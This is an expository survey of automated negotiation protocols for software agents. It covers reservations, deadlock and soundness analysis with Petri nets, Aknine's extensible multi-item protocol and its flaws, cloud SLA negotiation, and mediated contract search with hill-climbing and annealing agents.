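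A *reservation* keeps an offer open to one buyer for a fixed time. *A Concurrent Bilateral Negotiation Model for Open E-Markets* (Alrayes, 2015) uses reservation requests. Ana's agent might ask the hotel to hold a €420 room until 15:00 while it bargains with the airline. If the fare is €480 or less, the agent takes the room. Otherwise, it lets the reservation lapse.

This is convenient for Ana but costs the hotel money on average. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that Ben offers €450 in the meantime, and an even chance that Ana lets the reservation lapse. If Ben makes his offer, the hotel loses €30 if Ana takes the room and €450 if she doesn't and the room stays empty. The average loss is €24, so the hotel might reasonably ask for a deposit of about that much.

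To tie two items together, the agent has to hold both reservations at the same time. If the airline will hold a seat only until 14:00 and the hotel can't answer before 14:30, the agent has to commit to one without the other after all. (The Asynchronous Offers Protocol, which some simulations of centre agents use, is another attempt to ease this timing problem.)

### A deadlock in a Petri net

Reservations can also block each other. Suppose an airline has one seat left and a hotel has one room left, and Ana and Ben each need both. Ana's agent reserves the seat first, and Ben's agent reserves the room first. Each agent then waits for the item the other holds. This is a *deadlock*, a state in which no agent can make the next move.

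A *Petri net* is a diagram that makes such states easy to find. Circles called *places* stand for conditions, and boxes called *transitions* stand for events. A dot called a *token* sits in each place whose condition currently holds. A transition can fire when all its input places have tokens. Firing removes those tokens and puts new ones in its output places.

Ana and Ben's problem needs four transitions:

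- *Ana reserves the seat* removes the tokens from "seat free" and "Ana waiting" and puts one in "Ana has the seat".
- *Ana reserves the room* removes the tokens from "room free" and "Ana has the seat" and puts one in "Ana has both".
- *Ben reserves the room* removes the tokens from "room free" and "Ben waiting" and puts one in "Ben has the room".
- *Ben reserves the seat* removes the tokens from "seat free" and "Ben has the room" and puts one in "Ben has both".

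An arrangement of tokens is called a *marking*. If the seat and room are free at the start and both agents are waiting, the net can reach six markings. In three of them no transition can fire. Two of these are acceptable because one traveller has both the seat and the room, and there was only enough for one trip. In the third, Ana has the seat and Ben has the room, so neither can travel.

If both agents have to reserve the seat before the room, whoever gets the seat can also get the room. The net then has five reachable markings, and in both of the dead ones, one agent has a complete trip. Letting reservations expire also removes the deadlock, by adding transitions that put the tokens back. But the two agents could then reserve, time out and reserve again forever.

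In a *coloured* Petri net the tokens carry data, so one diagram can serve many agents. Giving every buyer, seller and message its own place would soon make the diagram unmanageable. In Dang and Huhns's net, each token is a message with a type, a sender, a receiver, an offer and a round number. The transition for a seller's counterproposal can fire only if the incoming message is a proposal or counterproposal, the negotiation is still in its first stage, and the offer isn't acceptable. It replaces the message with one that swaps the sender and receiver and has a new offer and the next round number.

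Dang and Huhns use the net to argue by hand that every negotiation ends. It contains three loops in which agents could go round forever:

- In the first stage, a buyer and a seller can exchange counterproposals endlessly. This stops if each of them has to concede at least some minimum amount every time, or if there is a time limit.
- In the second stage, a seller can switch back and forth between two buyers who keep outbidding each other. If Ana and Ben raise the price from €400 to €450 one cent at a time, they need 5,000 raises. With a minimum raise of €5 they need ten. Dang and Huhns also suggest discounting counterproposals more heavily as time passes, so that a newcomer has to beat the formal proposal by a growing margin.
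- A buyer can do the same with two sellers, and the same limits stop it.

The negotiations are guaranteed to end only because the designer adds minimum steps and time limits to the message rules. The published diagram omits time-outs and error handling. It follows one buyer and one seller, and shows the state of other negotiations only as a label on each message. Dang and Huhns mention that software can search coloured Petri nets for dead states, but their proof doesn't rely on such a search.

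### Letting a computer look for dead ends

Billington and colleagues checked the extended Contract Net with CPN Tools, a program that builds coloured Petri nets and can list all their reachable markings. For up to five bidders, they found that the protocol terminates correctly and that every step in it can occur. They also found that the agents agree at the end about who has a contract with whom, so a hotel never ends up recording a room sale that the buyer has not recorded. For larger numbers of bidders, they conjecture how many end states there are.

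Their model leaves out prices and lets the buyer make each decision arbitrarily, so the result covers any buyer that follows the rules, however it judges the bids. But the buyer in the model can also send definitive bids back as often as it likes, so the talks could go on forever. The claim that the talks converge rests on a separate proof by Aknine, Pinson and Shakun.

The model also assumes that messages may arrive out of order but never get lost, that all bids arrive before the buyer decides, and that every bidder has enough resources to bid on every task. Because of the last assumption, the search shows that the messages are compatible, but not that a hotel with one room can safely bid to two buyers.

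Such searches grow quickly as the modeled negotiation becomes more complex. *Towards Modeling and Simulating a Multi-party Negotiation Protocol with Colored Petri Nets*, by Bacarin, van der Aalst and colleagues, models a dairy negotiating one contract with four farms. The farms vote on a weekly milk quota and a minimum price and compete in an auction to supply blueberries, while one farm bargains with the dairy over peaches. The net has about 300 places and 200 transitions.

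Bacarin and colleagues couldn't list all the model's markings, even after they limited each value to the range from −1 to +1 and let chance make the decisions. They then split the model into three parts. They listed all the markings for the bargaining part, but could do the same for the voting part only after dropping two of the four farms, which left 6,387 markings. Their list for the auction part was still incomplete after 43,000 seconds (about 12 hours) and 241,569 markings. They used a desktop computer with one gigabyte of memory. A modern machine would get much further, but each extra farm multiplies the number of combinations.

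The search still found dead ends they hadn't expected. In one configuration, the net failed to put back the token that starts the next item's negotiation, so the remaining items were never negotiated. They found another fault in the steps after talks on an item fail and the dairy considers a new approach, but their fix works only for this example. Because they checked voting, auctions and bargaining separately, they could have missed faults in how the three affect each other.

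In *A Concurrent Multiple Negotiation Protocol Based on Colored Petri Nets*, Niu, Ren and colleagues (2017) use Petri nets to run negotiations that depend on each other, and report good experimental results for success rate, speed and outcome.

A sequel, *A concurrent interdependent service level agreement negotiation protocol* (Niu, Ren and Zhang, 2017), handles a customer who buys several cloud services and changes the order partway through. Each transition represents a whole negotiation, and the negotiations form chains in which each offer depends on the one before. A token passes along the chain as each negotiation finishes a round. An arc back to the start lets the first negotiation begin its next round while the later ones are still on the previous round. If a negotiation fails, the token stops there and the chain ends.

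When the customer adds a service, the program redraws the chain and rescales the weights. If a flight and a hotel each have weight 0.5 and the traveller adds an airport transfer with weight 0.25, the program divides each weight by their sum, 1.25, to get 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. But a chain scores 0 if any negotiation in it fails, so if the transfer joins the same chain and its negotiation fails, the chain scores 0 even if the flight and hotel are agreed. This rule is right for a hotel room but much too strict for a transfer, which the traveller could replace with a bus ticket.

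### When can a negotiation always finish?

Searching one protocol at a time gives answers only for that protocol and that number of agents. *On Negotiation as Concurrency Primitive* (Esparza and Desel, 2013) develops a general theory. Its basic unit is the *atom*, a single negotiation with a set of parties and a set of possible outcomes. The theory does not model how the parties reach an outcome, only which atom or atoms each party is ready to take part in next. An atom can take place when all its parties are ready for it. Every negotiation starts with one atom that involves everyone and ends with another that does too.

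Take a traveller, an airline and a hotel. The traveller plans to settle the flight first and then the room:

| What has happened | Traveller is ready for | Airline is ready for | Hotel is ready for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Flight talks | Flight talks | Room talks |
| Flight talks end in a deal | Room talks | Finish | Room talks |
| Flight talks fail | Finish | Finish | Room talks |
| Room talks end, with or without a deal | Finish | Finish | Finish |

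This works if the flight talks succeed. If they fail, the traveller and the airline are ready to finish, but the hotel is still waiting for talks that will never start. All three must take part to finish, so they are stuck. Esparza and Desel's example has the same fault. A daughter asks her father whether she may go to a party, and he can send her to her mother. If the mother is ready only for a talk with her daughter, the family gets stuck when the father says yes straight away.

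There are two easy repairs. The hotel can be ready from the start either to negotiate the room or to finish. Or the traveller can enter the room talks even when the flight talks have failed, to tell the hotel that the trip is off. In practice, the second repair means sending a rejection to everyone who is still waiting.

A negotiation is *sound* if every atom can take place in some run and the parties can reach the finish from any point they might get to. A sound negotiation may still never finish. In another of Esparza and Desel's examples, the parents can keep sending their daughter back and forth between them, but the negotiation is sound because she can give up after any round.

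A program can test soundness by listing every combination of positions the parties can reach. With 20 sellers that can each be in three positions, there could be 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Esparza and Desel proved that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Their proof builds a negotiation that simulates a computer with limited memory, using one agent for the machine's internal state, one for its position on the tape and one for each cell of the tape. The negotiation can finish exactly when the computation accepts its input, so a fast test for soundness would also be a fast way to predict whether such a computation accepts.

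The problem gets much easier if the parties keep fewer options open. A party is *deterministic* if it is never ready for more than one atom at a time. Esparza, Kuperberg and colleagues (2017), in *Soundness in negotiations*, settled most of the remaining cases:

| Kind of negotiation | Cost of checking soundness |
|---|---|
| Any | PSPACE-complete |
| No atom can repeat | coNP-complete (no known polynomial-time method) |
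| No atom can repeat, and every atom has at least one deterministic party | Polynomial time |
| All parties are deterministic, repeats allowed | NLOGSPACE-complete, so polynomial time and very little memory |

The first repair of the trip belongs in the third row, because the hotel keeps two options open but the traveller, who takes part in everything, is deterministic. The second repair belongs in the last row.

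In the market with Ana, Ben and two hotels, however, Ana is open to a deal with North or South, and North is open to a deal with Ana or Ben. If each deal is an atom, the one between Ana and North has no deterministic party. Many-to-many bargaining, where agents most need to keep their options open, therefore tends to fall outside the classes that are quick to check.

For deterministic negotiations, *Negotiation as Concurrency Primitive* (Desel, Esparza and Hoffmann, 2016) gives a method that shrinks the diagram step by step instead of listing the combinations. For example, if two outcomes of an atom leave every party ready for the same things, the method merges them. If an outcome only sends all the parties back to the same atom, it removes the loop. The diagram shrinks to a single atom exactly when the negotiation is sound. An earlier version of the method could run forever in a special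 case, which this paper corrects. Desel and colleagues also adapted the method to business processes and tried it on almost 2,000 workflows from industry.

The remaining atom is a *summary*, which lists the final states the parties could reach from each starting state. For the trip, these would be a flight and a room, a flight without a room, and neither.

Soundness also speeds up some other checks. Esparza and colleagues show that in a sound, deterministic negotiation without repeats, a program can quickly check whether two atoms could be under way at the same time. This matters when threads share a budget. If the flight thread and the hotel thread both read "€900 left" before either has spent anything, one might agree to €480 and the other to €450, exceeding the budget by €30.

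### Can some of the agents force an end?

A sound negotiation can always finish, but this may require every agent to cooperate. In *Negotiation Games* (Hoffmann, 2015), a coalition of agents tries to make the negotiation end, or end in a particular way, while the other agents resist. Each atom belongs to one side, which chooses its outcome. A third player decides which of the possible atoms take place next, and the coalition must succeed whatever that player does.

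In Hoffmann's example, a coalition controls an atom if its members are a strict majority of the atom's participants. A daughter wants to go to a party and can ask her parents alone or with her sister. If she goes alone, she talks to one parent at a time and lacks a strict majority, so the parents can keep sending her from one to the other forever. If both sisters go, they outnumber each parent and can force a yes or a no.

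Hoffmann proved that deciding such games is EXPTIME-complete even if all the parties are deterministic, so any method must take exponential time on some cases. If the negotiation is also sound, the problem takes only polynomial time. The same is true of sound negotiations that are *weakly deterministic*, which means that whenever a party has several atoms to choose from, some deterministic party takes part in all of them. Checking whether a deterministic negotiation is sound is fast, so it makes sense to do that before working out which parties can force which outcomes.

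Majority control suits a ballot, like the farms' vote on the milk quota, but not a bargain between two parties, where neither side can impose a deal. In Hoffmann's games, the designer can instead assign each atom to a side directly. An agent that can walk out of any talks can force the repaired trip negotiation to end, but it can't guarantee itself both a flight and a room.

### What a sound protocol still allows

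The repaired trip negotiation is sound, but it can end with a €480 flight and no room, which is worse for the traveller than staying at home. The definition of soundness does not rank one ending above another. A designer could remove this ending by making the flight deal provisional and adding one more atom, in which the traveller and the airline confirm or cancel once the room talks are over. That negotiation would also be sound, but the airline would have to hold a seat in the meantime, and the proof of soundness would give no basis for deciding whether it should.

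The proofs also assume that the agents follow the rules. If the hotel's program crashes after the start, the finish cannot take place, because it needs all three parties. A real protocol needs a rule for missing replies, such as treating them as rejections after ten minutes. Billington and colleagues' model has no deadline, and Esparza and Desel's diagrams do not represent time.

Some rules are easy to enforce because the partner can see a violation. Ana's agent can compare the formal proposal with the offer it pre-accepted, and reject the proposal if it is worse by the agent's own utility function. The rule that agents must concede in every round, which Dang and Huhns use in their termination proof, is harder to enforce. If the hotel raises its price by €5 and adds free breakfast, Ana can't tell whether this is a concession, because that depends on what breakfast costs the hotel. When there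 are several issues, a time limit is a safer way to guarantee that the negotiation ends.

All these methods also need the possible steps to be known before the talks start. If the hotel brings up an airport transfer halfway through, the diagram has no atom for it. Somebody then has to redraw the diagram and recheck it, unless the agents use an extensible protocol that already has rules for adding items.

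## A protocol that lets the items change during the negotiation

Suppose a traveller asks an agency for a flight, a room and museum tickets, and no supplier can provide all three on the traveller's terms. Under most protocols, the negotiation fails. Aknine's *New Mechanism for Multiagent Extensible Negotiations* (2014) proposes a protocol that lets suppliers offer items nobody asked for. A traveller who insisted on certain dates might then accept different dates if the package included guided tours of historic sites.

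According to Aknine, these negotiations differ from the usual kind in three ways. The items, the constraints on them and the dependencies between them can change during the negotiation. The agents have to synchronise their moves across items, because a deal on one may be useless without a deal on another. They also have to choose between alternative ways to continue, such as adding a guided tour or adding opera tickets.

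### What makes a negotiation extensible

Each agent keeps its own record of the negotiation, including the items under discussion. Let S(t) be the set of items in an agent's record at time t, and t₀ the start. The negotiation is *extensible* for that agent if, at some later time t,

S(t) ≠ S(t₀) and S(t) ∩ S(t₀) ≠ ∅

A negotiation is extensible if its list of items has changed but still contains at least one of the original items. Going from {flight, room} to {flight, room, museum} or to {flight} qualifies, but going to {train} doesn't. The definition depends on what the agents did, not on what the rules allowed, so a negotiation wasn't extensible if every supplier was free to add items and none did.

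Aknine assumes that the agency knows the suppliers it contacts sell the items it wants, and that a supplier adding an item knows the agency can interpret it and see how it relates to the request. In practice, the agents would need a shared catalogue of item types, so that "airport transfer" means the same thing to both.

The agency also states all its requirements at the start. This is a generous assumption, because a supplier that sees a $1,000 budget has little reason to offer the same trip for $850.

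All the agents know the time limit, which they can extend by agreement. Before the talks start, they agree on the point after which proposals and replies become binding, and on the penalty for withdrawing after it. Until that point, each agent can withdraw at least once without penalty. Aknine doesn't discuss how high the penalty should be.

### Three phases, and who is committed in each

Like the extended Contract Net, the protocol has a tentative round followed by a binding one. In the *exploration* phase, the agency sends out its request, suppliers make proposals, and anyone can leave without penalty. The *commitment* phase starts separately for each proposal, when the agency registers interest in it. The supplier then has to make a firm bid that is valid for a stated period. The *termination* phase starts when the agency confirms or withdraws.

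| Message | Sender | Purpose | Who is committed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cfp (call for proposals) | Agency | List the items and conditions | Nobody |
| Propose | Supplier | Offer items from the list | Nobody |
| Ext-Propose | Supplier | Offer a package that includes new items | Nobody |
| Refuse | Supplier | Decline the request | Nobody |
| Reject | Agency | Tell a supplier that a rival is ahead, and show it the rival's proposal | Nobody |
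| All-Reject | Agency | Turn down every proposal and show the best of them | Nobody |
| Reject-and-new-Cfp | Agency | Turn down every proposal and change the request | Nobody |
| Register | Agency | Mark a proposal as the favourite | Nobody |
| Bid or Ext-Bid | Supplier | Make the proposal firm for a limited time | Supplier |
| Accept | Agency | Take the bid | Both |
| Commit | Supplier | Confirm the deal | Both |
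| Abort | Supplier | End the talks and give a reason | Nobody, though the supplier may owe a penalty |

The Reject message makes suppliers compete openly, since each loser sees the offer it has to beat. It also makes new ideas easy to copy. If one supplier thinks of adding museum tickets, the agency passes the idea to the other suppliers, who can add the same tickets and charge $10 less. A supplier that expects this has less reason to look for good additions.

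Aknine is inconsistent about the firm bid. In the definition of the message, the bid differs from the earlier proposal only in its validity conditions. In the description of the agents' behavior, the supplier may bid something different. If the bid looks too expensive, the agency can reject the supplier for good, reject it for now or keep it waiting, but before rejecting it the agency should make sure that another supplier has a better proposal. Dang and Huhns have a stricter rule against baiting with a good tentative offer, which is to reject any final offer that is worse.

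### A trip to New York

Aknine illustrates the protocol with an agency called Paul and two suppliers. The exchange goes like this:

1. Paul calls for proposals for plane tickets from Paris to New York in July and a room for five days, with a budget of at most $1,000.
2. Supplier 1 proposes a plane ticket for $700 and a room for $400, which comes to $1,100. Supplier 2 refuses.
3. Paul rejects Supplier 1's proposal and ends the talks with Supplier 2.
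4. Supplier 1 can't lower its prices, so it adds museum tickets and offers all three items for the same $1,100.
5. Paul registers for this package.
6. Supplier 1 makes a firm bid, valid for 48 hours, with a penalty of 10%.
7. Paul can cancel within the 48 hours for free, or accept. If Paul does neither, it owes 10% of the price, or $110.
8. If Paul accepts, Supplier 1 either confirms the deal or backs out and pays Paul the penalty.

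The package still costs $100 more than the budget. If the budget is a strict limit, as it was for the traveller with €900, the package is worthless with or without the museum tickets, and Paul should refuse it.

The example makes sense if the budget is flexible. Suppose the flight and room are worth $1,060 to the user and the museum tickets are worth $50. Paying $1,100 for the flight and room alone would leave the user $40 worse off, but getting the tickets as well for the same price would leave the user $10 better off. If the tickets cost Supplier 1 $15, adding them is cheaper than cutting the price by at least $40, which it would otherwise have to do. The basic reason to extend a negotiation is that the new item is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller.

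But then Paul's request misleadingly presented the budget as a hard condition. Paul never uses Reject-and-new-Cfp, the protocol's message for changing the conditions, so Supplier 1 has to guess that $1,000 isn't final. If it had taken the request literally, it would have given up.

The example also breaks the protocol's own conditions in two places. An agency can send Reject only if it prefers another supplier's proposal, but Paul has no other proposal when it rejects Supplier 1, so it should have sent All-Reject. A supplier can send Abort only if the agency hasn't committed, but in step 8 Supplier 1 can send it after Paul has accepted. Aknine also doesn't define the Cancel message that Paul uses or the Pre-Reject message in the agency's diagram. These gaps would be easy to fix, but two programmers working from this description could easily build agents that can't interpret each other's messages.

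Supplier 1 is committed during the 48 hours, but Paul isn't. Aknine wants the protocol to favour neither side, and both sides can withdraw without penalty for a period, but the supplier's period ends when it bids and the agency's lasts until the bid expires. The supplier therefore bears the burden of waiting, like a hotel that grants a reservation.

### Two suppliers, one trip

Supplier 1 sells everything Paul needs, so the example doesn't test whether the protocol can synchronise separate deals. If an airline sells the flight and a hotel sells the room, the agency registers with each in turn until it has covered the whole request. It then has to accept both bids while both are valid.

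If the two periods don't overlap, the agency is in the same position as a buyer whose reservations don't overlap. Even if it accepts both bids in time, either supplier can back out by paying a penalty. A hotel that cancels a $400 room under a 10% penalty owes only $40, which covers little of the $700 the agency has spent on a non-refundable flight. The protocol has no message for accepting two bids together or not at all, so the agency bears this risk.

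### Choosing which item to add

To find items to add, a supplier measures the *semantic distance* between the requested items and the others it sells, using a catalogue that records how types of item are related. It then picks the closest ones that fit the user's constraints. This is a reasonable way to get a shortlist, but a close item may be of no use to the user. For example, a second hotel room is probably closer to the first than a museum ticket is, but someone travelling alone doesn't need two rooms.

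Once an agent has some candidates, it compares them with a *dominance* rule. If N is the original negotiation and Nⱼ and Nₖ are two ways of extending it, then for an agent with utility function U, Nⱼ dominates Nₖ if

U(Nⱼ) > U(Nₖ) > U(N)

This definition has a gap because it ranks two extensions only if both are better than the original. If the original, N, is worth 5, an extension worth 10 doesn't dominate one worth 4.

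A bigger problem is that the rule uses only the agent's own utility and leaves out how likely the other side is to agree. Suppose a supplier can add a guided tour, making the deal worth 10 points to it, or opera tickets, making the deal worth 7. The traveller has a 30% chance of accepting the tour package and a 60% chance of accepting the opera package. If failure is worth nothing and the supplier has time for only one offer, the tour yields 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 points on average and the opera yields 0.6 × 7 = 4.2, but the rule still ranks the tour first.

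When there is time for two offers, the rule puts them in the right order. *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time-Sensitive Domains* (Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues, 2015) proves that once an agent has chosen which offers to make, it should send them in falling order of its own utility, whatever the chances of acceptance. Offering the tour and then the opera yields 3.0 + 0.7 × 4.2 = 5.94 points on average, compared with 4.2 + 0.4 × 3.0 = 5.4 for the reverse order.

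The choice of offers should account for how likely each is to be accepted. Suppose the supplier could also add a boat trip worth 9 points, with a 20% chance of acceptance. If it chose by utility alone, it would offer the tour and the boat trip, for an expected 3.0 + 0.7 × 1.8 = 4.26 points. Baarslag and colleagues use a method that starts with the offer that has the highest expected result, here the opera, and keeps adding whichever offer raises the expected result most. It picks the opera and the tour, for an expected 5.94 points. They proved that this method is optimal if the cost of making more offers rises at a steady or increasing rate.

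The result also depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose the supplier has time for one extended offer and can then return to its original package, which the traveller will certainly accept. If the original is worth 5 points to the supplier, the tour yields 3.0 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 and the opera yields 4.2 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.2, so the tour becomes the better choice. The two are equal when the original is worth 4 points. Aknine's rule is therefore sensible when the supplier has a good fallback, but unreliable when the original list has already failed, which is the situation the protocol was built for.

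The rule suits the agency better than the supplier. If two suppliers have each proposed a package, the agency can compare the packages by their value to the user, because the suppliers are already willing to sell.

All these calculations need probabilities. Baarslag and colleagues assume that the agent has an estimate for each possible offer, that the chances are independent, and that the agent updates its estimates as the talks go on. For an item the traveller has never mentioned, the first estimate will be little more than a guess. The chances may not be independent either, because a traveller who refuses the tour when the total is too high will probably refuse the boat trip too.

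### When a longer list hurts

A wider choice of items can make agreement easier, as Aknine expects, but it can also make it harder. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, studied international negotiations and concluded that adding issues can create or widen a zone of possible agreement, shrink or destroy one, or let one side use power to gain at the other's expense.

Suppose a traveller would pay up to $950 for a flight and a room, and the supplier would accept as little as $900. The supplier then insists on a no-cancellation clause, which is worth $20 to it but makes the package worth $80 less to the traveller. The traveller will now pay at most $870 and the supplier needs at least $880, so no price is acceptable to both.

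According to *Tasks for agent-based negotiation teams* (2016), a survey of agents that negotiate as a group, a new issue makes trade-offs easier if the other side doesn't care about it, but makes agreement harder if the other side wants the opposite. The museum tickets make trade-offs easier because the supplier hardly minds giving them away.

In the exploration phase, a supplier can withdraw its earlier proposal when it sends an extended one, leaving only the package with the clause on offer. A rule that the smaller package stays open would prevent this. The rule would not have hurt Supplier 1, which was already willing to sell the flight and room for $1,100.

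An older protocol has a rule of this kind, although it protects the list of issues and not the offer. *Designing Responsive and Deliberative Automated Negotiators* (Faratin, Sierra and colleagues, 1999) described this protocol, so Aknine was wrong to write that no existing work had addressed negotiations with a changing list. The agents negotiate over telecom services for online meetings. Some issues, such as the price, are *core* and stay on the list throughout, but the agents can add or remove the others. For example, a service provider might ask only about bandwidth, and if it asks for a lot, the network provider might add packet loss, the share of data lost on the way.

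An agent that wants a different list of items proposes one in a separate exchange. The other agent can accept it, propose another list or withdraw from the exchange. If it withdraws, both go back to negotiating over the old list. The drawback is that the agents have to agree to discuss an item before either has made an offer on it. Supplier 1 could propose talking about museum tickets, but it couldn't say in the same message that they would be free.

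Faratin and colleagues choose which issues to add in much the same way as Aknine. An agent adds the issue and value that would raise its own score the most. For removals, they also describe a more cooperative method, in which the agent drops the issue whose removal brings the two sides' latest offers closest together. They point out that this can't work for additions, because the other side hasn't yet made an offer on the new issue.

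### Are the three propositions true?

Aknine states three properties of the extensible protocol and gives a short argument for each, but no full proofs.

A protocol is *individually rational* if no agent expects to do worse by taking part than by staying out, which counts as 0. This protocol meets that condition for an agent that always cancels in time and never accepts a bid it might regret. An agent whose cancellation message gets lost, or whose user is slow to reply, can end up below 0. The argument for individual rationality is that agents can leave without a penalty at any time unless they have confirmed, but Paul owes $110 if it lets the 48 hours run out, even though it never confirmed anything.

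The claim that the protocol is *robust to uncertainty* is less clear. Aknine wants to show that one agent's proposal or acceptance doesn't affect the others, and relies on penalties for this. Each agent is supposed to notice when the others' proposals vary and raise or lower the penalty accordingly. This conflicts with the earlier assumption that the agents fix the penalty before the negotiation begins. A fixed penalty also doesn't protect an agency left with a wasted flight.

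To show that the negotiation ends after a finite number of steps, Aknine suggests following the messages through each phase and checking for endless loops. The trip example contains such a loop, because Paul can keep rejecting proposals and Supplier 1 can keep making new ones until the deadline. The deadline ends the talks, and the agents can agree to move it. With a fixed list of items, a ban on repeating offers would eventually leave the agents with no offers to make, but that may not happen if suppliers can keep adding items. Faratin and colleagues were more cautious about their own protocol, writing that they couldn't guarantee it would end in general, but that deadlines would end it in most practical cases.

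Aknine draws the behaviour of the agency and the suppliers as Petri nets but does not report using a computer to search them for dead ends. A first implementation for travel bookings helped identify which strategies speed up agreement, but Aknine gives no figures for it. There is therefore no measurement of how often adding an item leads to agreement in a negotiation that would otherwise fail.

### When the customer changes the order

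In the protocol that Niu and colleagues designed for cloud services, the customer can request another service or cancel one during the talks, but the suppliers can't add any. Each service has its own negotiation, so the customer can't do what Paul did and accept a higher price on one item in return for a free extra. But unlike Aknine's protocol, this one keeps track of how the negotiations depend on each other.

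The protocol records dependencies in a graph, where an arrow from A to B means that offers in negotiation B depend on those in A. Dependencies run one way and carry over, so if B depends on A and C depends on B, then C depends on A. Suppose a traveller's hotel depends on the flight, and the traveller then asks for a transfer that depends on the flight and affects the hotel. The program replaces the arrow from flight to hotel with one from flight to transfer and another from transfer to hotel. If the traveller later cancels the transfer, the program restores the old arrow. After changing the graph, it updates the Petri net that runs the negotiations and rescales the weights of the services. *A Concurrent Multiple Negotiation Mechanism Under Consideration of a Dynamic Negotiation Environment* (2016), with Niu as corresponding author, had already used coloured Petri nets for negotiations that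 start or stop unexpectedly.

The customer also sets a goal for the share of chains that must succeed. After a change to the order, the program checks this share each time all the negotiations have finished another round, and it stops as soon as the goal is met. This saves time, but it treats all chains as equally important. If the chains are flight–hotel and flight–museum and the goal is one half, the program may stop with a flight and a museum ticket but no hotel.

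Niu and colleagues tested the protocol in CloudSim, a cloud computing simulator. The customer starts with four services. The second depends on the first, and the third and fourth each depend on the second. The researchers then added up to eleven services, removed one or two, or combined additions with up to three removals, always in a single round, and averaged the results over the possible cases. Each negotiation was about one number, and they set both sides' opening offers, limits, deadlines and concession strategies at random.

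As Niu and colleagues added services, the customer achieved complete success less often and partial success more often. Overall utility fell, then levelled off after about four additions. When they removed services, complete success became more common and utility rose slightly. They conclude that the protocol handles changes well.

We can learn little about the protocol from these results, because most of them would follow under any protocol. If each negotiation independently has a 90% chance of success, all four succeed 66% of the time and all fifteen 21% of the time.

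Part of the fall in utility may also come from the way they calculate it. They add up the weighted scores along each successful chain and then average over all the chains:

U = (1/l) × Σ (over successful chains) Σ (over services j in the chain) ωⱼUⱼ

Here l is the number of chains, ωⱼ is the weight of service j, and Uⱼ is its score. The weights add up to 1. With four equally weighted services and a perfect score on each, both chains come to 0.75, which is the best possible total. If the customer adds a fifth service of the same weight on a new branch, each weight drops to 0.2 and the best possible total falls to 0.6. If the customer instead inserts the fifth service between the first two, the best possible total rises to 0.8. Cancelling one of the two original end services leaves a single chain and a best possible total of 1. The totals before and after a change are therefore not on the same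 scale.

The random settings also ensured that both sides could always agree on a price, because the customer's limit was at least 450,000 and the provider's was at most 420,000. A negotiation could fail only because of timing, for example if a customer with 10 rounds faced a provider with 20 rounds that conceded almost nothing until the end. Each score depended only on that negotiation's own price, so the experiment included no shared budget and no hotel room that is worthless without a flight. Niu and colleagues also did not run a rival method, such as restarting all the talks whenever the order changes, which would have shown how much the updating saves.

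## Simulations of agents searching for a contract whose terms interact

Unlike Niu and colleagues, some researchers have simulated agents that bargain over a single contract whose terms affect one another. They generate random preferences for each agent, let the agents negotiate, and compare the result with the best contract a computer can find using every agent's scores.

### Why small concessions miss good deals

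Suppose a traveller is buying a flight and a room from one tour operator, and only the two dates are still open. Each cell gives the traveller's score and then the operator's:

| | Room from Tuesday | Room from Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Fly on Tuesday | 5, 5 | 1, 2 |
| Fly on Wednesday | 2, 1 | 8, 8 |

If the draft contract puts both the flight and the room on Tuesday, moving only one of them makes both agents worse off, so they refuse. Moving both at once would raise each agent's score from 5 to 8. The Tuesday contract is a *local optimum*, meaning that no single change improves it even though a better contract exists.

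When terms interact, an agent's utility can have many separate peaks, so the agent can reach a contract that no single change improves even though several changes together would. This can't happen to an agent whose scores for each term add up, because if several changes together help it, at least one of them must help on its own. It is easy to check every combination of two dates, but a contract with 100 optional clauses has 4,950 possible pairs of changes, 161,700 triples and about 10³⁰ versions in all.

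An agent usually bargains by starting from its favourite contract and conceding as little as possible each turn. Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts*, simulated two agents doing this. Each began near its own ideal and had to reduce the number of issues on which the two proposals differed until they agreed. In their examples, with 40 yes-or-no issues, the agents reached an optimal deal when the issues were independent, but when pairs of issues interacted, the final contracts averaged 94% of the best joint score (the sum of the two agents' utilities). The agents fell short because the contract that lowers an agent's utility least may differ from its current proposal on many issues, and the only sure way to find it is to check every possible contract.

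### Voting on changes to a draft

A companion paper, *Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003), tests a method that human mediators use. A mediator, here a neutral program, keeps one draft contract and proposes changes to it. The contract has 100 clauses, each either in or out. Each of the two agents has its own 100 × 100 table H of random numbers between −1 and +1, and scores a contract by

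U = Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ

where Sᵢ is 1 if clause i is in the contract and 0 if it isn't. A contract containing only clauses 3 and 8 therefore scores H₃₃ + H₈₈ + H₃₈ + H₈₃.

The mediator starts with a random contract, adds or removes one random clause, and asks both agents to vote. If both accept, the changed contract becomes the new draft. Otherwise the mediator tries another change to the old one. The agents come in two kinds:

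- A *hill-climber* accepts a change only if it raises its own score.
- An *annealer* also accepts some losses, with probability e^(−loss/T). The "temperature" T falls over time. A loss of 3 points has a 37% chance of acceptance when T is 3 and a 5% chance when T is 1, and by the end the annealer behaves like a hill-climber.

Accepting losses early lets an annealer leave a poor peak and cross to a better one. The table shows how close each pairing came to the best joint score, and how close each agent came to its own best:

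| Pairing | Joint score | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hill-climbers | 86% | 73% | 74% |
| Hill-climber and annealer | 86% | 99% | 51% |
| Two annealers | 98% | 84% | 84% |

When the issues were independent, hill-climbers averaged 98%, so the interactions account for most of their shortfall. Two annealers did better than two hill-climbers, but each agent did better by climbing, whatever the other did. An agent that climbed instead of annealing got 73% rather than 51% against a climber, and 99% rather than 84% against an annealer. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had annealed.

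Klein and colleagues tried two ways to stop a hill-climbing agent from exploiting an annealing one, and both only partly worked. Starting the annealer at a low temperature prevented the exploitation, but the joint score was then barely better than that of two hill-climbers. They also tried an agent that anneals at first and switches to climbing if its partner is a climber. It can detect a climber only after several hundred proposals, and by then the agents have already settled much of the contract. Against a climber, the switching agent scored 340 points to the climber's 500, while a plain annealer scored 180 to the climber's 700.

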